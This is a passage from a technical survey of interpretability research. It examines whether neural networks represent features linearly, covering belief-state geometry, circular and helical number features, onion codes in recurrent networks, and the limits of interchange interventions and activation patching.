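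The theory also predicted that a single attention head would fail when $x$ is above 1/3. The factor $1-3x$ is then negative, so a token's influence should switch sign with every step back, and a single head cannot do this because attention weights are never negative. Networks with one head did form incomplete belief patterns in this case, and adding a second head fixed them. The two heads copied vectors that pointed in opposite directions, with one head handling even distances and the other odd distances. The predictions fitted best when a state emitted its own token between 20% and 60% of the time. The figure in the original Mess3 experiment was 85%, so the predictions may describe that network less accurately.

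*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on another three-state process. After attention, a linear probe could recover the last eight tokens, and the network's output weights almost matched those of the best linear predictor based on those tokens. The network's predictions can therefore be explained by a weighted count of recent tokens, without assuming that it updates a belief.

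### Several hidden processes at once

Real data depend on many hidden things at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) imitated this by running five processes in parallel and merging their outputs into one of 432 tokens. The tokens' names don't show that each has five parts. A joint belief about all five processes assigns a probability to each of $3^5 = 243$ combinations of hidden states, which takes 242 dimensions. Five separate beliefs take two dimensions each, or ten in total, and lose no information if the processes are independent.

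The trained networks used the separate form. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, and the networks strongly tended to use separate beliefs even when the stream had 480 dimensions, enough to hold the joint belief. When the researchers varied one process and held the other four fixed, the activations moved mainly within two dimensions, nearly orthogonal to those of the other processes. This is composition by addition, which Olah's definition of linearity requires, with each process represented in its own plane.

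Whether a representation appears linear depends on how the states are labelled, as with disc colour in Othello. A probe for joint states would suggest a nonlinear code even in a network that represents each process linearly, because the probability of a joint state is the product of the probabilities of the separate states.

The researchers also replaced a share of the tokens with random ones, which links the beliefs in ways that the separate form cannot represent. The networks still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and made better predictions. Training therefore seems to favour separate codes at first, even when they make predictions somewhat less accurate. The researchers based this on regressions and measurements of variance, and did not test it with interventions.

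Two of the five processes cannot be generated by any hidden Markov process with finitely many states. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) had studied only such processes in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. The beliefs for these processes fill part of a disc, as in the mathematics of a single quantum bit, although the network is an ordinary one. An affine map also recovered these beliefs, again from all layers together, so the result does not depend on beliefs forming a simplex.

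### Untrained networks, longer training and natural text

The processes in these experiments have only three to five states each, and a simple process can make beliefs easy to read from almost any network. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained two-layer transformers on processes with four states and six tokens. Linear probes explained between 78% and 93% of the variance in the beliefs, but they did about equally well on an untrained transformer, and a probe that received only the last four tokens matched or beat both. Riechers and colleagues, however, found that randomly initialised networks gave a poor fit to the beliefs. The results probably differ because recent tokens nearly determine the beliefs in X's processes, and even random weights carry information about those tokens forward. Explained variance can also be high when the fine structure of a fractal set of beliefs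 is missing.

More training does not necessarily bring the representation closer to the exact Bayesian beliefs. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as in the original experiment, and the regression's error kept falling. In a single run that was ten times longer again, the error eventually rose, then seemed to level off. That network may have been converging to a representation close to the Bayesian beliefs but not equal to them.

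*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tested a larger model on more realistic data. A language model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions. The active direction changed according to a hidden Markov process in which each state could move only to its two neighbours on a ring. A linear probe on the activations of a 110-million-parameter transformer trained on this text explained 49% of the variance in the exact beliefs, compared with 41% for a model trained on text in which the state could jump anywhere. Most of the explained variance therefore came from recognising the eight states, and only a small part from information about how they follow one another.

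### Causal tests

Few studies have tested whether networks use these beliefs. X replaced the activation at one position with the average activation for a chosen hidden state. When tokens gave clear evidence of the state, the output moved towards that state's token probabilities, and using the average for a wrong state made the output worse. When tokens gave little evidence, the right and wrong averages worked about equally well, but the states' token probabilities were so similar that no replacement could have had much effect. X replaced the whole activation, so it didn't test whether the network uses any particular direction or plane.

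Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested the plane itself, using the original Mess3 network. They moved activations within the plane found by ordinary regression, which reproduces the fractal almost perfectly, and the output hardly changed. The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

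where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression has $\lambda = 0$, so a direction in which the activations barely vary gets an enormous weight if it correlates even slightly with the belief. A single direction with almost no variance held 92% of the squared weight.

The regression found a different plane when a penalty was added. The penalty was chosen by trying a range of values and keeping the one whose interventions worked best. Moving activations within this plane changed the output much as Bayes' rule predicts, and the average squared error of the interventions fell from 0.214 to 0.002. But the plane gave a visibly distorted triangle, with about 40 times the reading error. A plane found by training directly on the results of interventions also gave a distorted triangle.

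So the sharp fractal and the causal effect came from different planes. The network may still use linear beliefs, since Emneby and colleagues intervened at the final normalisation, just before the unembedding. With three tokens, the output depends on two differences between logits, which are also differences between log probabilities, so any plane that controls them should show a bent triangle. Repeating the test in an earlier layer would show whether the network computes with the undistorted beliefs before converting them into logits.

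The closest thing to such a test used a large model, Qwen-3-1.7B. Dai and colleagues put long sequences from hidden Markov processes in its prompt, without training it on them. They then changed an activation just enough for a linear probe to decode a different belief about the hidden state, using only the eight directions with the most variance. In many layers, this moved the model's prediction towards the one the new belief implies. For a process that required tracking the state over many tokens, the belief could be decoded in the first three layers, but even replacing the entire activation there did not have this effect. The belief could also be decoded in OLMo-2-1B, but none of the interventions moved its predictions in this way.

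## Features that no single direction captures

The circles of modular addition and the triangles of belief states need a plane instead of a single direction, but a linear function can still read them. Features that share the same directions and differ only in the size of their contributions are much harder to reconcile with the linear representation hypothesis, because no fixed subspace isolates any one of them. The evidence on both cases comes mostly from outside small transformers. The best-studied curved features are in large language models, and the clearest code based on size is in small recurrent networks.

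### When a plane is more than two directions

Every point in a plane has two coordinates, so one can describe any two-dimensional feature as a pair of one-dimensional ones. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues define when such a description is adequate. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that are either statistically independent, so that $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$, or never active at the same time. For example, the latitude and longitude of a place are independent, while dog breeds, with one direction per breed, are never active together because a dog has only one breed. A feature is irreducible if no such split exists.

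Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the researchers turned them into scores. For independence, they used the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations. For features that are never active together, they used the largest share of points that some linear function maps close to zero:

$$M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \varepsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Big)$$

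If each day of the week has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, the coordinate along Tuesday's direction is zero for the other six days, so the score is at least 6/7, or 86%. If the seven days are instead evenly spaced on a circle, no straight line passes through more than two of them, so for a small $\varepsilon$ the score is 2/7, or 29%. The score therefore distinguishes the two arrangements, even though a linear probe can identify the day perfectly in both.

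### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Two perpendicular directions could describe a circle, but both would be active for most points on it, and the training penalises active directions. The dictionary therefore tends to cover a circle with many similar directions. Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the planes in which the rebuilt activations varied most.

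Researchers found circles in GPT-2 small for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. The GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups on the two scores combined. Few of the other groups had an obvious meaning, and the researchers do not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them. Activations in the circular groups varied most in strength, which changed the radius of the circle, so the full shape is closer to a cone. This fits Olah's definition, in which each day has its own ray from the origin.

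The researchers tested whether models use the circles by giving the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got 8 and 10, about as many as random guessing would get.

In the two larger models, the researchers fitted a plane in which the starting days lie on a circle. They then moved the activation to the point for a different day, calculated from the label alone, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. The plane is therefore nearly sufficient to convey the day to the rest of the model, though the experiment doesn't show that it is necessary. Testing points across the plane in Mistral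 implied that the day is encoded in the angle. The phrase "very early on Monday" also produced a point shifted towards Sunday, so positions between the days on the circle are meaningful too.

### Helices and longer curves

Ordinary numbers do not start again after seven or twelve, so a circle alone cannot represent them. A helix can, because it combines a circle with a straight line:

$$x(n) = \big(n,\; \cos(2\pi n/T),\; \sin(2\pi n/T)\big)$$

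Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that several language models with billions of parameters represent numbers on a generalised helix, with one linear component and circles of several periods. On the circle with period $T = 10$, 41 and 51 are at the same point and 42 is 36 degrees away, whereas on the line 41 is closer to 42 than to 51.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a longer curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The model can predict line breaks in fixed-width text, although it receives only tokens. To do this, it adds up token lengths to count the characters in the current line. The counts lie along a curve in a low-dimensional subspace, and a family of dictionary features covers the curve, with each feature active over one stretch. Attention heads then "twist" the curve so that the model can compare the current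 count with the line width. Later, a flat boundary separates cases where the next word fits on the line from cases where it doesn't. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applied the same set-up to openly available models and also found features that respond most strongly around particular positions in the line.

None of these models is small, and researchers understand only parts of the circuits involved. But the line-break study suggests one way curved and linear features can work together. The model represents the count along a curve while manipulating it, and uses a linear representation for the decision that depends on the count.

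### A Fourier peak without a linear code

Researchers often detect circles by looking for peaks in a Fourier transform, as Nanda and colleagues did with modular addition. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied this transform to the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 in many language models. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every one, including word vectors that predate transformers. Even a Fourier transform of how often each number appears in the training text has these peaks.

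They then trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens of text and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit (its remainder after division by 10). They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect accuracy. A transformer with about 300 million parameters scored 85, or about 87% accuracy. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored at chance, although its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

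A theorem explains how this is possible. Sort the $N$ numbers into $T$ classes by their remainder, and let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of class $r$ and $\mu$ the average of all the embeddings. The total Fourier power $\Phi_T$ at period $T$ and its harmonics satisfies

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert\mu_r - \mu\rVert^2$$

The peak thus measures how far apart the class averages are. But a linear probe also requires the members of each class to stay near their average, at least along the directions that separate the classes. The peak doesn't measure this scatter.

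In an example by Fu and colleagues, the embedding is a single number, calculated from the last digit and the remaining digits:

$$e(n) = 5\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10\rfloor$$

If $B$ is 0.03, all numbers that end in 3 lie between 15 and 18, and those that end in 4 lie between 20 and 23. Each last digit has its own band, so a linear classifier can identify the digit perfectly. If $B$ is 50, the numbers 13, 14 and 23 are at 65, 70 and 115. The embeddings are in counting order, so the last digit repeatedly runs from 0 to 9. A linear classifier can divide the line into at most ten intervals and therefore classifies at most 10.9% of the numbers correctly. The peak at period 10 has the same height in both cases, because changing $B$ shifts the averages of all ten classes by the same amount.

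The theorem's other half covers the case where there is no Fourier power at a period. The class averages then coincide, so no linear probe can separate the classes perfectly. Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can even beat chance, which is slightly too strong. The two classes of XOR also have the same average, and a linear probe still gets three of the four cases right.

The LSTM's embeddings varied widely within each class along the directions that mattered. Its best ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any direction was about a hundredth of the transformer's. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to a running sum as in a transformer, raised the LSTM's score to 39. When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one drawn at the usual frequencies, the transformer's peaks survived, but its score fell to chance.

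The LSTM's embeddings seem to reflect little more than how common each number is, so they are a poor example of a nonlinear code. The result is a warning against treating Fourier peaks as evidence of a feature. This warning applies less to the modular-addition studies, since Nanda and colleagues also showed that their network fails without the directions they identified.

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on addition alone. When each number up to 999 was a single token, the embeddings varied with the random starting point and the training algorithm, and linear probes for remainders performed near chance. When numbers had up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, probes for the last digit were almost perfect. Apart from carrying, each output token for these longer numbers is a sum modulo 1,000, so the task includes modular addition.

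### A circle of months, but ordinary addition

Showing that a model uses a circular representation does not necessarily show how the model computes. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating six places around the circle of months.

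To locate the addition, they searched for small subspaces in which swapping activations between two prompts changes the answer as predicted. At the last token, they could swap the starting month with nearly 100% success just before the MLP of layer 18. After that MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, and the answer had become available instead. But their probes didn't reveal a reliable circle for the resulting month until layers 22 to 25.

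They then swapped activations between tasks. Inserting the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Inserting activations from questions about months into addition problems gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never gave a month. The model also distinguished a sum of 9 from a sum of 21. Both lead to September, so they would have been the same point if the model had added on a twelve-month circle.

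The addition still uses circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues traced it to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. Switching these neurons off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. Each neuron adds its output along a circle of one period. Two of them handle odd and even sums, and without them the model gives more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. Moving the activation around these circles changed the answer as intended for days, months and hours, but the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, so the circles alone may not fully determine the answer.

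This is consistent with the interventions on the circles of days and months, which changed the starting day or month at its own token, where Feucht and colleagues also found a circle. The circle seems to identify the input, which a later step turns into a number. The shape of a feature is therefore weak evidence about the algorithm, unless we can tell from the weights how later layers use the feature, as we can for much of the modular-addition circuit.

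### What the hypothesis gives up by allowing subspaces

Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can accept all of these curved features by allowing a feature to have its own subspace. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense, and the circles also count as linear under Olah's revised definition. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the hypothesis in several ways.

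The wider hypothesis rules out much less. Seven points always fit in a six-dimensional flat space, wherever the network puts them, so the claim that the days of the week occupy a subspace is empty unless it specifies fewer than six dimensions, such as two.

The vector arithmetic that worked for "king" and "queen" also fails here. On a circle of radius 1, the step from Monday to Tuesday has length 0.87. The step from Thursday to Friday is equally long but points in a direction 154 degrees away. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Thursday gives a longer vector that is still closest to Thursday. One matrix that rotates the plane by a seventh of a turn moves every day forward correctly. This operation is linear, but adding a single vector cannot replace it. Researchers who steer a model by adding the average difference between two sets of activations would miss such a feature or move it wrongly.

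What counts as one feature depends on the data. If the prompts mention only Monday and Thursday, the two points lie on a line and the circle disappears. The definition of an irreducible feature is purely statistical, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, so a feature can meet it even if the network doesn't treat the coordinates as a unit.

The wider hypothesis still rules out some ways of encoding features. Under it, a longer vector in the same direction should mean more of the same thing, and different features should not need the same subspace at the same time.

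### Storing a sequence by magnitude

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that break both of these rules. The networks are gated recurrent units, or GRUs, trained to repeat a sequence of up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 possible ones. A GRU processes one token at a time, and its only memory of the sequence is a single vector, so that vector has to store both the tokens and their order.

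A simplified version of the finding needs only two tokens, $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0, 1)$. The network stores the first item's vector plus 0.4 times the second's.

| Sequence | Stored vector |
|---|---|
| A, A | (1.4, 0) |
| A, B | (1, 0.4) |
| B, A | (0.4, 1) |
| B, B | (0, 1.4) |

A linear probe can read the first item, which is A whenever the first coordinate is larger than the second, but it cannot read the second item. All four vectors lie on one straight line, and the second item is A, B, A, B from the top of the table to the bottom. A linear probe can cut this line only once, so it gets at most three of the four cases right.

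The network can still recover both items, one after the other. From $(1, 0.4)$ it outputs A, the larger component. It then receives A as its next input, subtracts $(1, 0)$ to get $(0, 0.4)$, and outputs B. Longer sequences work the same way if each item is 0.4 times the size of the one before it, because all the later items together add up to less than 0.67 and so cannot outweigh the first. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

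This code satisfies one of Olah's two conditions for linearity and violates the other. Features combine by addition, because each item contributes a fixed vector whatever the other items are. But scaling a vector doesn't simply change a feature's intensity, since $(0.4, 0)$ means an ordinary A in second place rather than a weak A in first place. Allowing features to be subspaces instead of single directions doesn't fix this, because both places use the same plane.

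Csordás and colleagues compared three interventions to test how their trained GRUs stored the sequences. The first swapped a separate subspace for each position, and the second swapped subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. The third subtracted a learned vector for the old token and added one for the new token, both scaled by a factor that depends on the position. The table shows how often the network correctly repeated the altered sequence after each intervention, and how often a linear probe could read the whole sequence.

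| Size of the GRU's vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scaled token vectors | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% | 1% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% | 1% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% | 31% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% | 89% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% |

The smallest networks are strong evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis, at least for GRUs, because none of the linear methods worked on them, although they repeated 95% to 97% of sequences correctly. The largest networks had a separate subspace for each position, as the hypothesis predicts. Scaled token vectors worked on both the largest and the smallest networks, so that success does not prove that a network stores its sequence by magnitude.

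Lack of space only partly explains the onion code. With 30 tokens and nine positions, a linear code with a separate direction for each token at each position would need 270 directions, far more than the 64 dimensions available. But when the researchers trained GRUs of size 64 that did not receive their own outputs as inputs, a linear probe correctly read 89% of whole sequences, so these networks had learned a mostly linear code in the same space. An onion code is useful only if the network can peel it, which requires receiving each output back as an input.

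A general-purpose nonlinear probe can fail even when the information is present. In Othello, a nonlinear probe could read disc colour when a linear one failed, which revealed a nonlinear code. But for the GRUs of size 64, a nonlinear probe that read all positions at once recovered only 4% of sequences, whereas a probe that read and removed one item at a time recovered 97%.

### Would a transformer store things this way?

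Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn onion codes, but they didn't test any transformers. Braun wrongly cites their study as also finding such codes in small language models. A transformer has less need for an onion code, because it keeps a vector for every position and its attention heads can go back to any of them. An onion code also gives access to its items only in a fixed order, so it suits copying a list better than looking up a single item.

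Braun credits Krasheninnikov and Krueger with another argument, that normalisation favours representing features as directions. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) explains that layer normalisation moves every vector onto the surface of a fixed ellipsoid. No attention head or MLP that takes normalised input could therefore detect a feature stored only in the overall length of the residual stream.

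This argument works against codes that use total length, but an onion code depends on relative size. Dividing $(1, 0.4)$ by its length gives $(0.93, 0.37)$, in which A still outweighs B by the same factor. The four stored vectors now lie on an arc instead of a line, in the same order. A straight boundary cannot separate the first and third points on an arc from the second and fourth, so a linear probe for the second item fails too. Normalisation can make peeling easier, because once the network has subtracted A, it scales the remaining $(0, 0.4)$ back up to $(0, 1)$. Csordás and colleagues included a normalisation step in their peeling probe, which made it much faster to train.

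Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, worked out what normalisation does to a quantity that starts as a length. They analysed a single attention layer that counts the spaces in a text of up to $L$ tokens. In their construction, the vector for $n$ spaces is proportional to $A + nC$, where $A$ and $C$ are perpendicular and $C$ is $\omega$ times as long as $A$. Normalising it keeps only its angle,

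$$\theta_n = \arctan(\omega n)$$

so the counts lie along an arc. If $\omega$ is small, the start of the arc is nearly straight, and a linear function can read the count as

$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{1+\omega^2n^2}}$$

With $\omega = 0.001$, a count of 100 comes out as 99.5, just close enough to round correctly. The normalisation turns a size into a slightly curved feature in a plane, which a linear function can read only approximately.

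However, some of the learned vectors must be long to magnify very small differences in angle. Shaffy and colleagues proved that the required length grows in proportion to $L$ without normalisation, $L^{3/2}$ with plain normalisation after attention, and $L^{3/4}$ when a learned rescaling follows the normalisation. Normalisation with rescaling can therefore reduce the vector length needed for counting, even though normalisation removes the length that carried the count. These results describe the best possible weights in a model without MLPs or residual connections, and training may not find those weights.

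Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tested how much the length of the whole activation vector matters in trained transformers. They either rotated the activations of the language model Pythia-410M in a random direction or rescaled them, moving them equally far either way. For a small displacement, rotation raised the prediction loss by 0.368 and rescaling raised it by only 0.009. But rescaling did more damage to the model's ability to choose the right verb form for a subject. A larger displacement lowered accuracy on that task from 89.5% to 69.1% with rescaling and to 87.9% with rotation.

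Length therefore matters despite normalisation. One likely reason is that normalisation applies to the input of each sublayer and not to the residual stream itself. When the stream vector is longer, what later layers add changes its direction less. Vardhan and Teja found a different pattern in models with another type of normalisation, so their result may not carry over to all transformers. The result is also not direct evidence about onion codes, because rescaling a whole vector leaves the relative sizes of its parts unchanged.

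Some small transformers contain something similar to an onion code. In the networks that Piotrowski and colleagues trained on hidden Markov processes, an older token contributed a shorter vector in the same direction as a recent one. But these networks need only the sum of the vectors, which approximates a belief about the hidden state, not the separate tokens. So the code resembles an onion code if the features are the individual tokens, but it is linear if the feature is the belief.

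The tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues would be a good place to test for an onion code, because its register tokens store several nodes of a path in one vector. One could try to replace a single node, first using a separate subspace for each level of the path, and then using the same node vectors at every level but with a different scale for each. The large GRUs responded to scaled vectors even though their codes were linear, so only a failure of the first method would point to storage by magnitude.

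## What interventions can and cannot establish

Someone who knows a circuit's algorithm should be able to predict what happens when one of its intermediate values changes. Researchers tested such predictions in Othello and Sudoku models by moving activations along directions found by probes. A more general method starts with the whole algorithm, written as a list of variables and the rule that computes each one from the others. Researchers run the network on a source input, copy the activations that should hold one variable, and patch them into a run on a base input. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether its output matches the network's. This is called an interchange intervention, and interchange accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs match.

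In causal scrubbing, which Brinkmann and colleagues used on the tree model, researchers swap activations that should hold the same value and expect the model's output to stay the same. In an interchange intervention, the swapped values usually differ, and the algorithm predicts a specific new answer.

### Swapping along learned directions

To make a swap, researchers need to know which part of an activation holds the variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, used gradient descent to find it. Their method, distributed alignment search, rotates the activation with an orthogonal matrix $R$, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back:

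$$h' = R^{\top}\big((I-D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

Here $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for the rest. Training adjusts only $R$, to bring the network's output after each swap as close as possible to the algorithm's. When only one coordinate is swapped, the formula reduces to the single-direction patch that Kniazev and Fijalkow used on Sudoku, but training chooses the direction for its effect on the output rather than for how well it predicts a label.

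Researchers normally choose the number of coordinates by hand, but *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes a variant that learns this number too. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, saves computation by learning only the directions that take part in the swap instead of the full matrix.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes "$p$ and $q$", where each input is 0 or 1. Its two neurons hold

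$$h = p\,(0.94,\ 0.34) + q\,(-0.34,\ 0.94)$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Let the base input be $p=0$, $q=1$, with $h = (-0.34, 0.94)$, and the source input $p=1$, $q=1$, with $h = (0.60, 1.28)$. If the first neuron held $p$, copying its value from the source should make the answer "true". The copy gives $(0.60, 0.94)$ and a score of −0.26, so the answer is still "false". Swapping along the direction $(0.94, 0.34)$ instead gives $(0.60, 1.28)$ and a score of 0.08, which is "true" as predicted. The network does implement the algorithm, but its variables lie along directions between the neurons.

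Geiger and colleagues then trained a three-layer network without attention to take two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm first computes whether each pair matches. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, the search reached an interchange accuracy of 100% in the first layer, 57% in the second and 50% (chance) in the third. Swapping whole neurons never did better than 73%.

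A perfect score on an intervention test can still be misleading about what a network has computed. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, a language model, after training it to classify whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word. They found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". A second rotation split this subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word. The subspace therefore held the two words, from which a later step could work out the relation, but it may not have held the relation itself. In the network for pairs of objects, the same test failed to recover an individual object from the subspace, which suggests this network had computed whether the pair matched.

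### If the map can be anything

An interchange intervention can use any invertible map, not just a rotation, because researchers can apply the map, swap coordinates and then undo the map. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any such map is allowed, almost any network matches almost any algorithm that solves the same task.

Numbering the inputs shows how the proof works. Suppose the map sends the activation for input 3 to $(3, 3)$, the one for input 8 to $(8, 8)$, and so on, and the first coordinate is meant to hold the algorithm's variable. Copying that coordinate from input 3 into input 8 gives $(3, 8)$. No input produces this pair, so the inverse of the map can send it to any unused activation. The pair determines the algorithm's output when the variable comes from input 3 and everything else from input 8. The inverse then only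 has to send $(3, 8)$ to an activation from which the network produces that output. Interchange accuracy is then perfect, even if the network never uses the variable.

The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own coordinate, in the right order of computation, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
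- The network already solves the task. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel, so the map cannot correct the network's mistakes.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable and prove that transformers with random weights almost always satisfy the second. The third can fail when a model has too few dimensions for each token to be the top prediction on some input, though this seems rare in practice.

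A theorem that a map exists does not show that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of objects, using a reversible neural network as the map. Interchange accuracy no longer declined from layer to layer and was close to perfect in all three. With the most complex map, it exceeded 80% even on an untrained network. Accuracy for one algorithm, which stores only the first object, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible network.

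They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. The models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned this task and those with 31 and 70 million had not, but a nonlinear map could match the algorithm to all four. On untrained models, the interchange accuracy was close to 100%. The theorem does not cover such models, because its fifth assumption excludes them.

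### Linearity as a restriction on the method

These results create what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss any variable that the network stores nonlinearly, but success means very little if they allow any map.

For example, the linear search failed in the third layer of the network for pairs of objects, perhaps because the network had already combined the two comparisons into its answer, or perhaps because it stored them nonlinearly. A nonlinear map can succeed in either case, so its success would not show which explanation is correct.

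Linearity is thus partly a constraint that researchers impose on their search. A successful linear search is evidence of linearity only for the variable it finds. Lee and colleagues note in their survey that a substantial share of the literature uses the linear representation hypothesis mainly to justify linear tools, rather than testing it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. That would be stronger evidence for the hypothesis if researchers had searched for nonlinear variables as often as for linear ones.

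One reply to the dilemma is that a map that works like a lookup table should fail on inputs it was not trained on. In the Pythia experiments, the training and test sentences differed but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still worked perfectly and the linear map fairly well. So the dilemma is much less severe for maps that have to generalise, though the theorem doesn't establish how much generalisation is enough.

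Another reply is that linear maps can distinguish between algorithms. Sutter and colleagues trained networks on a task with two equivalent solutions. If $p$, $q$ and $r$ each record whether a pair of objects matches, one algorithm computes "$p$ and $q$" and "$q$ and $r$", then checks whether either is true. The other computes "$p$ or $r$", then checks whether both this and $q$ are true. They trained each network to store the intermediate values of one of these algorithms in chosen neurons. From the second layer on, linear maps reached perfect accuracy for the algorithm the network was trained to use, but only about 65% or 75% for the other. Nonlinear maps were nearly perfect for both. But this test favours linear maps, because values stored in separate neurons are already linearly represented. It does not show that a linear map would pick the right algorithm if the network stored its variables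 differently.

Researchers can also restrict the map without requiring it to be linear. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends assigning separate parts of the system to each variable, checking for causal influences that the map ignores, and changing several variables at once. It presents these measures as a partial solution.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features into a combination that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. With a more flexible map, a rotation followed by another linear step, a subject's gender could end up controlling whether a verb was singular or plural.

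### A patch that activates a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a related problem with patches along a single direction. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant, and only the third carries the number.

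Patching from a source input of 5 into a base input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, changes the activation from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This is what we would expect if the direction held the number, even though the patch did not change the third unit, which carries it. Along this direction, the two inputs differ only in the disconnected first unit, and the patch transferred that difference to the dormant second unit. As in the proof about arbitrary maps, the result depends on an activation that no input produces, since the second unit is normally 0.

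To see whether this happens in a real model, Makelov and colleagues used a circuit in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had traced for the same indirect-object task as in the Pythia experiments. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-Inhibition heads, write a signal at the last position that mainly shows whether the repeated name came first or second. The Name Mover heads in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the output. The signal has two values, so it could lie along a single direction.

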